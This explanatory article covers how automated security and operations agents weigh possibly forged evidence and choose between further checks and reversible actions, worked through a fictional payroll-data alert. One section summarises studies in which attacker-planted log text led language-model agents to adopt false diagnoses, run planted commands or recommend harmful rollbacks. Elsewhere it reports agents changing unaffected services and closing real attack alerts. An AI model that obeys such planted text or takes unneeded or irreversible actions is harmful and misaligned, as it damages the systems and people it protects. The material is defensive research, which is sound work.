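# When an AI security or operations agent should keep checking and when it should take a reversible action

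## The decision an automated responder faces

A company's monitoring software raises an alert about the payroll server. A service account, which programs use and no person logs into, is copying payroll data to an address outside the company. An intruder may have taken over the account. Or the company may have changed payroll providers last week without telling the people who run the monitoring, and the copying is a legitimate first scheduled transfer. Of past alerts like this one, 10% were real intrusions. The incident is fictional, and all its figures are illustrative.

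Suppose an automated agent receives the alert before any human analyst does. A responder is an automated agent that reads signals about a computer system and can act on that system. A signal is any evidence it reads, such as an alert, a log entry, a measurement or a message. The responder has to decide when to step in and what to do, and Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, treats the two decisions as dependent on each other. While the responder keeps reading, an intruder, if there is one, keeps copying data. But stepping in at once may cut off a legitimate payroll run.

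### What a responder can read and what it can change

Security responders work alongside a security operations center, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection tools send the team far more alerts than it can study. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for automating these centers, puts the volume at 10,000 to 100,000 a day, most of them false. So the work starts with triage, in which an analyst opens the alert, looks at what else was happening around it, and either closes it or escalates it for deeper investigation.

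*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on investigating security alerts. The agent starts from one alert and can search security records for related alerts on the same machine, events involving a given user name or network address, or unusual spikes. These searches only read data. A responder with wider authority can also carry out containment, which means taking action to limit a suspected intruder. *SENTINEL-RL* gives the examples of isolating a machine, blocking a network address and disabling an account, any of which can interrupt the business.

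Operations responders look after services that are failing, typically because of a bad configuration, a faulty release or broken hardware. Engineers call this work site reliability engineering. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 90 staged failures. Its agents read metrics (measurements over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs, and traces (records of a single request's path through the services that handle it), and they can run commands that change the live system. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) kept agents on duty for runs of about sixty faults, woke them every two minutes and gave them 19 tools. Some of the tools only display information, while others restart a service, add capacity, roll back a release, change a configuration or repair source code.

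Whether a tool can only read or can also act matters more than whether it is used for security or operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, found 13 systems that researchers had evaluated on operational work. Eight could only read. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, but none of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. In security, *AgentSOC* (2026) describes most language-model tools as "copilots" that suggest actions and rely on people to investigate. There is therefore much more published evidence on how well agents read than on how well they act.

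### Four possible moves

With the payroll alert open, the responder can check further. A check is a step that gathers more evidence and leaves the defended system unchanged, such as looking up where the service account logged in from, or asking the finance department whether the provider changed. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow a distinction from cognitive science that fits here. Turning a single face of a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube in your hands changes nothing except which side you can see. They call the second sort of act epistemic, and in their formal rule the option of committing now, at no cost, always sits in the list beside the possible epistemic acts. Checking is then something the responder chooses and pays for. (Some of their epistemic acts are experiments that disturb the thing under study. Those do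 not count as checks here.)

The responder can isolate the server from the network, which is a reversible action. This stops the copying and leaves the files where they are, and the responder can reconnect the server later using the access it already has.

The responder can take the drastic step of wiping the server and rebuilding it from clean copies. This removes the intruder's foothold on the machine, but it also deletes anything that wasn't saved elsewhere. Hammar describes shutting down compromised systems as another common but drastic response, and says it was key to stopping the 2017 WannaCry attack.

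Finally, it can leave the server alone and close the alert. This is often riskier than it looks, because a closed alert may not be reviewed again, and a leak of payroll data can't be undone.

### What each mistake costs

The losses below are in thousands of dollars.

| Move | If the transfer is harmless | If it is an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the server alone | 0 | 100 |
| Isolate the server | 6 | 6 |
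| Wipe and rebuild | 40 | 0 |

The table counts only avoidable losses, meaning losses that depend on the responder's choice. The bottom right entry is zero because the company has to rebuild the server after a real intrusion whatever the responder did first, so the rebuild isn't an avoidable loss. The loss from isolation is 6 in both cases because payroll work stops for a while. Checking further has no row because its loss is the effort and delay of the check plus the loss from whichever action follows it.

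The table shows two errors the responder can make. Acting against something harmless carries a loss of 6 or 40, depending on how drastic the action is, and missing a real intrusion carries a loss of 100.

Agents make both kinds of error. In *SRE-Marathon*, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls aimed 22% of its changes with one language model, and 35% with another, at services the incident hadn't affected. Four other agents did this with 10% to 20% of their changes under at least one of the two models, while a few, including the coding agent Claude Code, did it rarely or never. Misses look more widespread. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst closed 70.2%. These rates may not hold for newer models or for later stages of an attack, such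 as the theft of payroll data, because all five designs used a language model from April 2025 and nearly all the attack alerts came from someone scanning web servers for weaknesses.

A responder can easily avoid either error by committing the other. If it closes every alert, for example, it never disturbs a harmless transfer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an older operations-research analysis, describes a similar dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. Any report of a low miss rate should therefore include the number of alerts the system passed on. Tsegai and colleagues give both figures for their improved design, in which one agent challenges each proposed verdict and another demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. The design missed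 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier designs. Since about 18% of the alerts came from the attack, most of the extra load was work that analysts should already have been getting. However, the team designed the system after studying failures on those same alerts, so the results may overstate its performance.

### How a signal should change the responder's mind

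The 10% in the payroll incident is a prior probability, the chance of an intrusion before the responder considers the next piece of evidence. Odds express the same chance as the ratio of real alerts to harmless ones. If 10 alerts in every 100 are real and 90 are harmless, the prior odds are 1 to 9.

Now suppose the responder looks at the login records and finds that the service account has connected from a machine it never used before. In this invented company, 60% of real intrusions of this type involve such a login, and so do 10% of the harmless alerts. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, here 6. It measures how many times more probable the signal is if there is an intrusion than if there is none. To update, the responder multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

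(1 / 9) × (60% / 10%) = 6 / 9 = 2 / 3

Odds of 2 to 3 mean 2 chances out of 5, so the updated probability is 40%. Counting alerts gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such alerts, 100 are real, and 60 of those show the unfamiliar login. The other 900 are harmless, and 90 of those show it too. So 60 of the 150 alerts that show the unfamiliar login are real, or 40%.

A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the probability. If the records show only familiar machines, 40 real cases remain against 810 harmless ones, and the probability drops to 4.7%. The responder can keep multiplying as more signals come in, as long as each one adds new information, which a second log line about the same login does not.

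These probabilities turn the loss table into a choice. The responder weights each loss by the chance that it will happen:

| Probability of intrusion | Leave alone | Isolate | Wipe and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (familiar machines only) | 4.7 | 6 | 38.1 |
| 10% (before the login check) | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| 40% (unfamiliar machine) | 40 | 6 | 24 |

At a 10% probability of intrusion, isolating the server already has the lowest expected loss. The unfamiliar login makes an intrusion four times as probable, so isolation remains the best move. Only the reassuring result would change the responder's decision.

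The result of this calculation depends heavily on the prior, which people tend to forget. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, the same unfamiliar login would raise the probability to only 0.6%. Neglecting this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the effect makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detectors. When real attacks are rare enough, even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alerts than true ones.

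Language-model agents also have trouble interpreting a search that finds nothing. One design that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result lowers the probability of an intrusion only to the extent that an intrusion would have left records where the agent searched. If the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour, the result would be empty whether or not there was an intrusion, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should not change.

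### Why forged evidence is different

The misleading evidence discussed so far arises by chance, as much of it does in practice. On the test network that Hammar used, the number of security alerts rose and fell with the number of ordinary customers, so a busy afternoon could look a little like an attack. Clark and colleagues deliberately add such noise to their staged failures, for example programs that crash and recover on their own, unrelated to the real fault. These errors don't depend on what the responder is about to decide. They happen at a steady rate that the company can measure from past cases, and the likelihood ratio already allows for it. The 10% of harmless alerts with an unfamiliar login is one such rate.

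A forged signal is one that somebody wrote or altered to mislead the responder. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses two imaginary computers to explain how deliberate attacks differ from random faults. Murphy's computer suffers random faults, and engineers know a lot about building software that survives them. Satan's computer, a phrase he takes from Anderson and Roger Needham, contains an intelligent adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

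That adversary can push the responder toward either error. An attacker who wants to disrupt the company could fake signs of data theft on the morning of payday so that the responder takes the payroll server offline. An intruder who wants to steal data will instead manipulate the reassuring signals that lead the responder to close the alert.

The figures for the login check came from past intruders, 40% of whom happened to connect from familiar machines. Suppose that intruders learn about the check and start connecting from familiar machines as often as harmless programs do, which is 90% of the time. A familiar login is then equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the true probability of an intrusion stays at 10%. A responder that still uses the old figures will calculate 4.7% and close the alert. It expects an average loss of 4.7 from closing the alert, but the actual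 average loss is 10, compared with a loss of 6 from isolating the server.

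## Weighing signals that an attacker may have written

The familiar-login check stopped working because the intruder could control what the login records showed. Many other signals have the same weakness. Telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that a system produces about itself, contains a lot of text that outsiders typed. For example, logs usually keep the username from a failed login and the address from a request for a web page that doesn't exist. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists usernames, web addresses and domain lookups among the fields that an attacker can fill in freely. An attacker can do this without breaking in, because the defender's own software records the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

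Before applying a likelihood ratio to a signal, the responder has to consider who could have written it, whether that party gains if the responder believes it, and which other signals the same party controls.

### Who could have written it

Often an attacker could have written some fields of a record but not others. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, describe an agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy storage folder in the cloud. They separate the fields that the cloud provider fills in, such as which credential made a request, from the fields that the visitor supplies, such as file names. Their system uses only the provider's fields to group events into visits. Their prototype doesn't yet shorten the visitor's text and mark it clearly as data before a language model reads it, but they consider both steps necessary before real use.

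A field that the provider fills in can still mislead. If an intruder makes a request using the payroll service account's stolen password, the provider will correctly record that the account made the request.

Here are the three questions applied to four signals in the invented payroll incident:

| Signal | Who could have forged it | Who gains if the responder believes it | What else that party may control |
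|---|---|---|---|
| The network log shows copying | Anyone who can write to the log collector | Someone who wants the payroll server offline | Every alert that draws on the same log |
| The server's own monitor is silent | An intruder with control of the server | The intruder | The server's files and local logs |
| The login came from a familiar machine | An intruder who has taken over that machine | The intruder | Everything else that machine records |
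| An email confirms a new payroll provider | Anyone who has broken into a staff mailbox | The intruder | Any reply from the same mailbox |

Asking what an attacker would gain from a signal can give the responder reason to trust it as well as to doubt it. An intruder who controls a server has a strong reason to silence its monitor and no obvious reason to set it off, so the responder can trust an alarm from that monitor much more than its silence.

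### What a forger may want

A forger may want the responder to do the damage, as in the faked data theft on payday. *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 1998, RFC 2267) describes a version of this in attacks that flood a machine with connection requests carrying false return addresses. If those addresses belong to a real organisation, the machine's administrator may block all traffic from it, cutting off people who had nothing to do with the attack. The administrator then "unwittingly becomes an accomplice of the attacker". An automated responder with the power to block addresses could make the same mistake within seconds.

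The remedy in the memo narrows down who could have written the address. An internet provider knows which range of addresses each customer network uses, so it can drop any packet that leaves the network with an address from outside the range. An attacker can still borrow a neighbour's address from within the range, but the victim then at least knows which network the flood came from. (RFC 2827 later replaced the memo.)

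Forgery meant to get an alert closed can be harder to notice because it may consist of a missing signal. For example, a monitor that an attacker has silenced looks the same as one with nothing to report.

An attacker may also plant evidence just to cause delay. An intruder who is copying payroll files gains from every hour the responder spends reconciling contradictory evidence. The planted evidence only has to look worth checking. Asking only who gains if the responder believes a signal would miss this case, so the responder should also ask who gains from the time it takes to investigate.

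### Why repeated alarms stop adding evidence

An attacker who can forge one signal on a channel (the route by which signals arrive) can usually forge the others too, so repeated signals on the same channel are weaker evidence than independent signals would be.

Suppose a detector reads the network log and fires in 90% of intrusions and 10% of harmless cases. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9. Four independent alarms have a joint ratio of 6,561, which would convince nearly anyone.

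Now suppose that in 5% of harmless cases somebody has forged the channel, so that the detector fires every time. (An intruder would hardly fake alarms about their own intrusion, so the 90% stays as it is.) A harmless case can then produce a run of alarms in two ways. Either a forger is at work, which has a probability of 0.05 and guarantees the run however long it is, or no forger is at work and the detector makes a separate mistake every time. For *k* alarms in a row, the joint likelihood ratio is:

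0.9^k / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^k)

The table shows the results, along with the probability of an intrusion if the responder starts from 10%.

| Alarms in a row | Ratio, ignoring forgery | Ratio, allowing for forgery | Probability, ignoring forgery | Probability, allowing for forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 81 | 13.6 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 729 | 14.3 | 98.8% | 61% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 13.1 | 99.9% | 59% |

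The ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20, no matter how many alarms come in, because the numerator is at most 1 and the 0.05 in the denominator never shrinks. By the third alarm, about 98% of the harmless cases that produce the same alarms are forgeries, and further alarms don't help rule out a forgery.

The ratio eventually falls because a genuine detector misses one intrusion in ten, so a long run without a miss is slightly suspicious. Each further alarm multiplies the top of the fraction by 0.9 and leaves the bottom almost unchanged. After 29 alarms in a row, the ratio drops below 1 and the alarms become evidence against an intrusion.

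Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. In the model, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, rates based on an earlier experiment. But 1% of the line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and in those a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues note that this result fits a rule in ancient Jewish law, which required a court to acquit a defendant in a capital case if the judges condemned him unanimously.

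In their model, bias affects guilty and innocent suspects equally often, so a very long unanimous run returns the probability to its starting value of 50%. In the payroll model, the probability keeps falling towards zero because only the harmless cases contain forged alarms.

The ceiling applies however careful the forger is, but the ratio falls only if the forger makes the detector fire every time. A forger who knows that the detector normally misses one intrusion in ten could leave out one alarm in ten, and the ratio for an unbroken run would then climb towards 20 and stay there. So the responder shouldn't take a few missing alarms as a sign that the rest are genuine.

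Ignoring forgery can lead the responder to wipe a server that it should only have isolated. With the losses in the payroll example, wiping the server beats isolating it only when the probability of an intrusion is above 85%. At the second alarm, the estimate of a responder that ignores forgery rises to 90%, and it expects wiping to cost 4 on average (in thousands of dollars, as before). The true probability is 60%, so wiping costs about 16 on average, compared with 6 for isolating.

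The 5% chance of forgery in a harmless case is the least reliable number in this calculation. A company can count its past false alarms, but it can't count forgeries that nobody noticed, and the rate could jump as soon as somebody learns how the responder behaves. It's more useful to work out how low the rate would have to be to change the decision, which in this example is about 1.3%. Above that, no number of alarms on this channel can raise the probability to 85%. A company probably couldn't show that its network log is that trustworthy, so the responder shouldn't wipe the server based on that log alone. The log can still justify isolating the server, which requires far less evidence.

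### When two signals disagree

Suppose the detector on the network log has fired once, which puts the probability of an intrusion at 41%. The server's own monitor, however, is silent. In the company's past cases the monitor stayed silent in 20% of intrusions and 95% of harmless cases, so silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. The responder multiplies the two ratios by the prior odds:

(1 / 9) × 6.2 × (20% / 95%) ≈ 0.15

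Odds of 0.15 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 13%. The silence has cancelled most of the effect of the alarm.

But the monitor runs on the server that the intruder may have taken over. Suppose an intruder has a 50% chance of silencing it. Then the monitor is silent in the 50% of intrusions where the intruder has switched it off, and in 20% of the remaining half, where it simply misses what is happening. That makes 60% in total:

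(1 / 9) × 6.2 × (60% / 95%) ≈ 0.44

The probability is now about 30%. If intruders could always silence the monitor, its silence would be almost no evidence, and the probability would be 42%, roughly what it was after checking the network log.

In the payroll incident, isolating the server has the lowest expected loss at both 13% and 30%, so this correction doesn't change the decision. It would if such alerts were more often innocent. With a prior of 4%, the responder would calculate 5% without the correction, where leaving the server alone has the lowest expected loss, and 14% with it, where isolating the server does.

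Tampering weakens an alarm from the same monitor much less. The monitor fires in 80% of intrusions when nobody interferes with it, and in 5% of harmless cases, which gives a ratio of 16. If intruders silence it half the time, it fires in only 40% of intrusions, but the ratio is still 8. Combined with one alarm from the network log, this raises the probability of an intrusion from 10% to about 85%. Alarms from the network log alone, however many there are, never raise it above 61%. The comparison assumes that someone who forges the network log can't also set off the monitor on the server, and the company would need to check that assumption.

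### Why a majority vote doesn't settle it

When signals conflict, going with the majority works if the sources make their mistakes independently. For example, if five independent tools each raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, three or more will be wrong together in only 0.9%.

Now suppose all five tools read the network log, which somebody has forged in 5% of harmless cases. In those cases all five are wrong, and the majority is wrong in 5.8% of harmless cases overall. Adding fifty more tools would only lower that to about 5%. The vote also gives each tool the same weight, so five tools reading one forged log would outvote one accurate record from another source.

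The responder should instead group its signals by who could have forged them. It calculates one joint ratio for each group, as in the table of repeated alarms, and multiplies ratios only across groups. The grouping takes some care because two products from different vendors may receive their records through the same collector, and an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to reach two otherwise unrelated systems.

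*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs an intruder's steps from damaged logs. A language model suggests what a missing step might have been. A conventional program then looks for a matching identifier, such as a file number or a network connection, in a source that the intruder couldn't alter. If the program finds no match, the system can keep the step as a guess, but each guess uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the system stops and reports that it has insufficient evidence. In a test with 70% of the targeted logs deleted, precision (the share of findings that were correct) stayed above 84%, and the system stopped safely in 95.7% of investigations rather than inventing a chain of events. Deletion is a comparatively easy test because it leaves a gap, whereas a forged record gives the system something false to match.

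Zhao and colleagues assume that at least one source of the right kind survives. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker can't suppress every channel at once. Every method of weighing signals needs an assumption like this. If an intruder can write everything the responder reads, and makes it look exactly as it would in a harmless case, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the responder is left with its prior. So the payroll company may learn more by calling the finance department on a number it already had than by searching the server's own logs ten more times.

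### How language models handle planted text

The arithmetic so far assumes that the responder treats a signal only as evidence. A language-model agent can fail to do this when it reads a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a log field that any visitor can fill in contains a sentence explaining why a service is failing and how to fix it. A visitor could have written that sentence whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1.

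Agents have often given such text far more weight than that. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied an attacker who had no account or inside knowledge and could influence the logs only by using an application's public pages. The attacker caused errors and left text in the logs that offered a false explanation and a harmful remedy, such as going back to an older software version with known security holes. The team tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful remedies five times. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials.

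The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o, the older of the two models, and 84% of the time against GPT-4.1. Both models are now more than a year old. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The team checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The false explanation mattered more than outsiders' ability to write to the log. When the team replaced it with ten standard prompt injections, most of them pretexts for ignoring the rules, none worked, even on the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious about half the time and mostly ignored it otherwise. The agent accepts a plausible diagnosis more readily because its job is to find one.

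Pasquini and colleagues also noticed that agents tended to add true details to the false diagnosis. In one case the agent included the exact version of the web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. This detail isn't evidence for the diagnosis, which still rests on a single forged channel. But a human reviewer might take the version number as confirmation, since an outsider shouldn't know it.

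Newer models vary widely in how often they obey planted commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) had eight models debug cloud services and planted commands in the logs they read, using 32 attacks with five trials each. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet spotted the attack in 72% of trials but ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous in 19% of trials. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text affected its work even though it didn't obey. The effect is less clear for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on logs with an attack (16%). Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and didn't validate the method, so the smaller differences may not mean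 much.

A responder that only reads can also be misled by planted text. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, classify log entries, summarise them and recommend a response, as a security analyst would. They tested four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each condition. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions and text made to look encoded failed almost completely, but false claims of authority and imitations of the log's own formatting often worked.

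The table shows how often the most successful kind of text worked for each task, and then the average over all kinds and tasks.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average, all kinds and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
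| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the risk because they include two kinds of text that hardly ever work, and an attacker would use one that does. Restricting the model to fixed answers gave the best average but did worse at classification than marking the fields as untrusted. The restriction limits only what the model writes, after it has already read the planted text. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, and the corruption was hard to spot because the model usually left the attack out or described it mildly. A filter that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every case. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and a single model, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

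Software that scans text for prompt injections hasn't helped much either. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detectors, of which two missed every planted diagnosis and the third missed 85%. Shah found that detectors that recognised the planted commands in isolation mostly missed them inside a log. None of the three that scanned the logs caught more than one of the 32 attacks.

The defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose works out in advance which parts of the log outsiders could have written, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends a unique marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any place where the marker appears. From then on, the tool replaces the text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent sees it. The same text always gets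 the same label, so the agent can still tell when one visitor has caused twenty errors. People can still read the original logs.

With this defence in place, none of the earlier attacks succeeded, and the agent did its ordinary work about as well as before. On twelve staged faults, with three attempts at each, it succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it. However, nobody had redesigned the attacks to get around the defence. The defence can fail if the setup misses an input, or if a log entry has no regular structure for the tool to recognise.

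Replacing outsiders' text with labels may also suit operations better than security. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this text contributes little to diagnosing a fault, and their test supports this. In security work, however, it can be the main evidence. Some of the malicious entries that Pandey and Bhujang used contained a recognisable attack in the web address, and replacing the address with a label would hide the attack from the agent. To avoid this, a conventional detector could scan the original text and pass only its result to the language model.

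The payroll case shows a further limit of the defence, which only addresses outsiders who write through public inputs. An intruder who has taken over the payroll server can switch off its monitor and write to the parts of its logs that the tool treats as trustworthy. The responder would then be reading clean, well-formed records that the intruder wrote, and it would have to discount them just as it discounts the silent monitor.

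## Sorting responses by whether they can be undone

A responder that may be reading forged records will sometimes act on a false belief, so it matters whether it can undo its actions. In the illustrative figures for the payroll incident, isolating a harmless server costs $6,000 and wiping it costs $40,000.

The middle of an incident is a bad time to work out which actions can be undone, so the company should draw up a list of permitted responses beforehand. It should start with everything the responder's credentials allow, which can be far more than the responder's designers had in mind. For example, a responder with an administrator's password can isolate the payroll server but also delete the backups.

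### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggests a default rule for each. The last column below applies the classes to the payroll company.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely | Read the login records |
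| R1, restorable | The agent restores the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private case file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Rent a spare server and cancel it for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Changes to access, credentials or availability also belong here | Ask every time | Reset the service account's password |
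| R4, irreversible | Nothing reverses the consequence or makes up for it | Never act alone | Send payroll records to an outsider |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. First, the earlier state must be recorded in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the agent must be able to write that state back with the access it already has, without another person's help. An audit log might show exactly which permissions an account used to have, for example, but it doesn't give the agent the authority to restore them. Third, nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

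An action takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unclassified action counts as R4. The classes assume that the action works as requested, so they don't cover a restart command that crashes the server.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme, with four categories, for agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (In computing, the term normally means an action that has the same effect however often you repeat it, which would include blocking a network address.) Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file reverses creating it. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further step leaves things acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. All other actions are irreversible.

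Zhai and colleagues treat that email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, because a correction doesn't make the recipients forget what they read. Zhai and colleagues also ask only whether an inverse exists, not whether the agent has permission to use it. Waghmare and Sufi's stricter test suits a responder better, since the outsider watching its actions may be the intruder.

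Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, it has to compensate for it, however well it plans afterwards. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it has a practical use. To make mistakes easier to correct, a company may need to give its tools a proper undo function rather than buy a more capable model.

### What it takes to undo common responses

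The table below lists responses that security and operations teams often use. The details vary by system, so a company would need to check each row against its own systems.

| Response | What undoing it requires | What remains afterwards | Can the responder undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate of requests | The previous setting | Delayed or rejected requests | Yes |
| Block traffic to an address | Removal of the new rule | Broken connections and missed messages | Yes |
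| Isolate a machine | A management connection that survives the isolation | Interrupted jobs and missed deadlines | Yes, if that connection works |
| Revoke a login session | A new login by the user or program | Possibly lost unsaved work | No, but the user usually can |
| Reset an account's password | A safe way to deliver the new password to every person and program that needs it | Failed jobs wherever someone forgot to update it | Usually not |
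| Roll back software | The old version, and data that it can still read | Old bugs and security holes | Sometimes |
| Wipe a machine | A clean, recent backup | The loss of everything newer than the backup, including evidence | No |

Restoring the old password after a reset would be a poor remedy, even if the system allowed it, because an intruder may know that password. Software rollback also needs caution, because the earlier version may have known security holes. Pasquini and colleagues included a rollback to such a version among the harmful remedies they planted in logs.

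Nearly all of these responses change access, credentials or availability, so Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts most of them in R3. A rate limit that the responder can lift in a second is therefore in the same class as a password reset that takes several people a morning to sort out. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 includes both actions that need a person for recovery and all changes to access and availability, regardless of who can reverse them.

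Under the default rule for R3, the responder would have to wake somebody up before isolating the payroll server at night. The scheme lets a company lower an action's class in its own environment if it documents the reason, unless the action discloses something. For the payroll server, the reason could be that the responder has reconnected it in tests using only the responder's own access. That would make isolation reversible in the practical sense, but it still wouldn't meet the conditions for R1, because an intruder may notice it and react.

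An action's class can also depend on when it is taken. If the responder isolates the payroll server on a quiet Sunday and reconnects it two hours later, little may have changed. If it isolates the server just before the bank's deadline for payroll transfers, reconnecting the server afterwards won't get the staff paid on time.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools. Of these tools, 333 only read data. Among the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) as R4 and only 31 as R1. These figures describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them, and all the labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

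In a later review of 150 tools, Sufi rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and differed for 73, of which 67 were in a higher class. Disagreement was greatest for R1, where Sufi left one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to higher classes.

A single reviewer who helped write the paper can't establish which set of labels is right. Some of the disagreement came from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure. But the R1 labels are the most doubtful, and a company that copied these labels would rely on them most, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking.

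Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see when their rules would have paused the agent. In 29 runs, an attacker had achieved a goal through an action the researchers could identify. A simple rule requiring the agent to ask before any change would have paused 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also pauses an agent that has read data and is about to contact an unapproved destination, would have paused all 29.

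All 11 extra cases depended on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. Counting such requests as ordinary reading dropped the score back to 18. Treating them as possible leaks is reasonable because the address in a web request can carry stolen data. The distinction also matters for checks, because a responder that opens a suspicious link to investigate it may alert the intruder, even though the payroll server stays unchanged.

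The additional protection required few extra interruptions. In 1,209 harmless runs, the researchers' rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule 1,895. Both average about 1.6 requests per run, so classifying the actions more finely did not reduce requests as the researchers had hoped. The replay also can't show what the agents, or the people approving their actions, would have done after a pause.

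### When restoring the earlier state destroys later work

An undo can work as designed and still do damage if someone has changed the system after the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file, making a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then undoing the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests.

A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had edited the file since. This protected the colleague's edit but left the agent's mistake in place. A third method compared the versions to remove only the agent's change. It worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line.

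Databases had the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the agent then deleted the table. The database looked as it had at the start, but the new row was gone. In Git, which tracks versions of files, going back one version removed a colleague's later change from the current history and kept the agent's. These were small, hand-picked tests with one change at a time, so they don't show how often such losses happen in practice.

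Restoring a saved copy of firewall rules can be an equally serious mistake. Suppose a responder saves the rules, isolates the payroll server, and later restores the saved copy. If an analyst has blocked the intruder's address in the meantime, restoring the copy deletes the block and lets the intruder back in. The responder should instead remove only the rule it added, after checking that nobody has changed it.

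### Systems that plan for undo

Some agents record their changes so that they can undo them. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes an operations system in which separate agents detect, diagnose and repair faults. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026), STRATUS makes repairs in limited batches and saves the state of the system before each one. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses a batch if a measure of severity shows that it made the problem worse.

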